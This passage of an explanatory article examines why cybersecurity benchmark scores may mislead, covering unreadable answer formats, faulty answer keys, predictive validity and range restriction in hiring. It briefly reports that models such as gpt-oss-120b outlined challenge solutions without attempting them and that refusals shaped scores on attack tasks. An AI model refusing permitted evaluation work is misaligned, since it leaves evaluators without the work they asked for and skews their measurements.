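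A model can score low for several reasons unrelated to its security ability. It may answer in a format that the scoring program can't read, as Meta found with two models on its chemistry and biology questions. A score well below chance is a warning sign of this. Wrong answer keys can also lower scores, especially in a test like CyberCertBench's PRO version, where filtering may have increased their share.

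Refusals are a particular problem in security. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes outlined how to solve a challenge without attempting it, perhaps because of its safety training. *Beyond Success Rate* found that refusals could largely determine newer models' scores on attack tasks, and that GPT-5.6's results differed between two periods with different account statuses. When a model refuses tasks, a low score doesn't show how well it would do with its safeguards off.

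A low score also matters less if the missing fact is easy to look up. For example, all five models tested in CTIBench missed a question about an obscure ATT&CK number, but an analyst or an agent with access to the catalog could find it in seconds. A mistaken belief about how digital signatures work is more serious, because someone who holds it may not realize they need to look anything up.

### Do quiz scores predict how well people do their jobs?

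Psychologists say a test has predictive validity if people who score higher on it go on to do better work. The six human studies behind these benchmarks can't show whether this is true of their tests, because they don't report how well participants did their jobs. The CATS researchers also didn't validate their tests for hiring.

Scores had a clear link to experience on CyberMetric but not on SECURE. A link to experience is a poor substitute for a link to job performance, because someone can spend ten years in a job without becoming good at it.

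A direct study would test practitioners, then measure their work some months later, such as by counting the real incidents they correctly identified. If the true correlation between test scores and work performance were 0.3, a study of about 85 people would have an 80% chance of detecting it. RSAC had more than three times as many players, but each gave only nine answers, too few to measure individuals reliably.

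Hiring decisions can hide a relationship between test scores and job performance. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants, which means that someone in the top half on the test has a two-in-three chance of being in the top half at work. If a company hires only the top half on the test, the correlation among its employees falls to about 0.33, because their test scores vary less. A certificate could therefore be useful even if the correlation among certified practitioners is weak.

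A strong correlation between people's question scores and their performance in security work wouldn't necessarily hold for models. A person who knows a firewall's commands has often learned them by configuring firewalls, so the score also reflects practical experience that the test doesn't measure directly. A model may have learned the same commands from text alone.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that no one can yet guarantee that current benchmarks reflect professional competence, and they call for long-term comparisons between AI agents and practitioners in real security operations. Shing-hon Lau, who co-wrote the 2024 white paper, suggests also measuring how much a model improves a person's work. To do this, researchers could randomly give half of a group of analysts access to a model while all of them investigate the same incidents. If the analysts and the model all took a knowledge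 quiz beforehand, researchers could also test whether quiz scores predicted unaided performance and whether the model helped most where the analysts knew least.
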